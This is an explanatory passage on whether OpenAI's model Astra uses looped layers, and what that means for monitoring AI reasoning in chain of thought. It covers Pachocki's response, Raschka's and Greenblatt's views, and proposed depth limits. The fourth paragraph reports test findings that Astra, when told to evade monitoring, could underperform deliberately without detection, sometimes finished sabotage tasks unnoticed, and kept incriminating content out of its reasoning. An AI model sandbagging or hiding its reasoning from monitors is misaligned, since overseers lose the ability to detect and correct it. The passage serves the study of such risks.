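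In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which calls monitoring imperfect but promising. Pachocki was among them, as TNW (2026) points out. The agreement came under strain on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra used looping. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relates. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.)

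Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied the looping. Raschka thinks looping is likely, but notes that twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

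A factor of two may matter more than it sounds. The same post cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers could do such tasks at about six times the length. According to the post, though, the exact figure is very uncertain, and repeated layers would probably add less than new ones.

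Astra's reasoning did become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor "a core goal of the research program", but also wants methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

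The overview doesn't mention looping, and Pachocki gives three other causes in his essay. First, an agent's reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool calls, which developers have to supervise, and that supervision can also shape the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing anything down. This third cause is related to architecture, because looping adds computation before each token. Raschka observes that chains of thought may also be shorter because a model makes fewer mistakes. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without a version of Astra that differs only in its layers.

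Many critics worry more about the next models than about Astra. Greenblatt has asked whether OpenAI could raise the number of passes with little or no further training, as Geiping and colleagues did when they ran their model with 64. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", but it is unclear what limit it should set. Under one proposed definition, a model still reasons in text if it performs at most 100,000 sequential operations between readable tokens. GPT-3 performs about 400 per token, so a model could loop through a network of that depth 250 times and still comply. Geoffrey Irving, citing conversations with experts on circuit complexity, replies that a depth limit is of little use unless it is very low.
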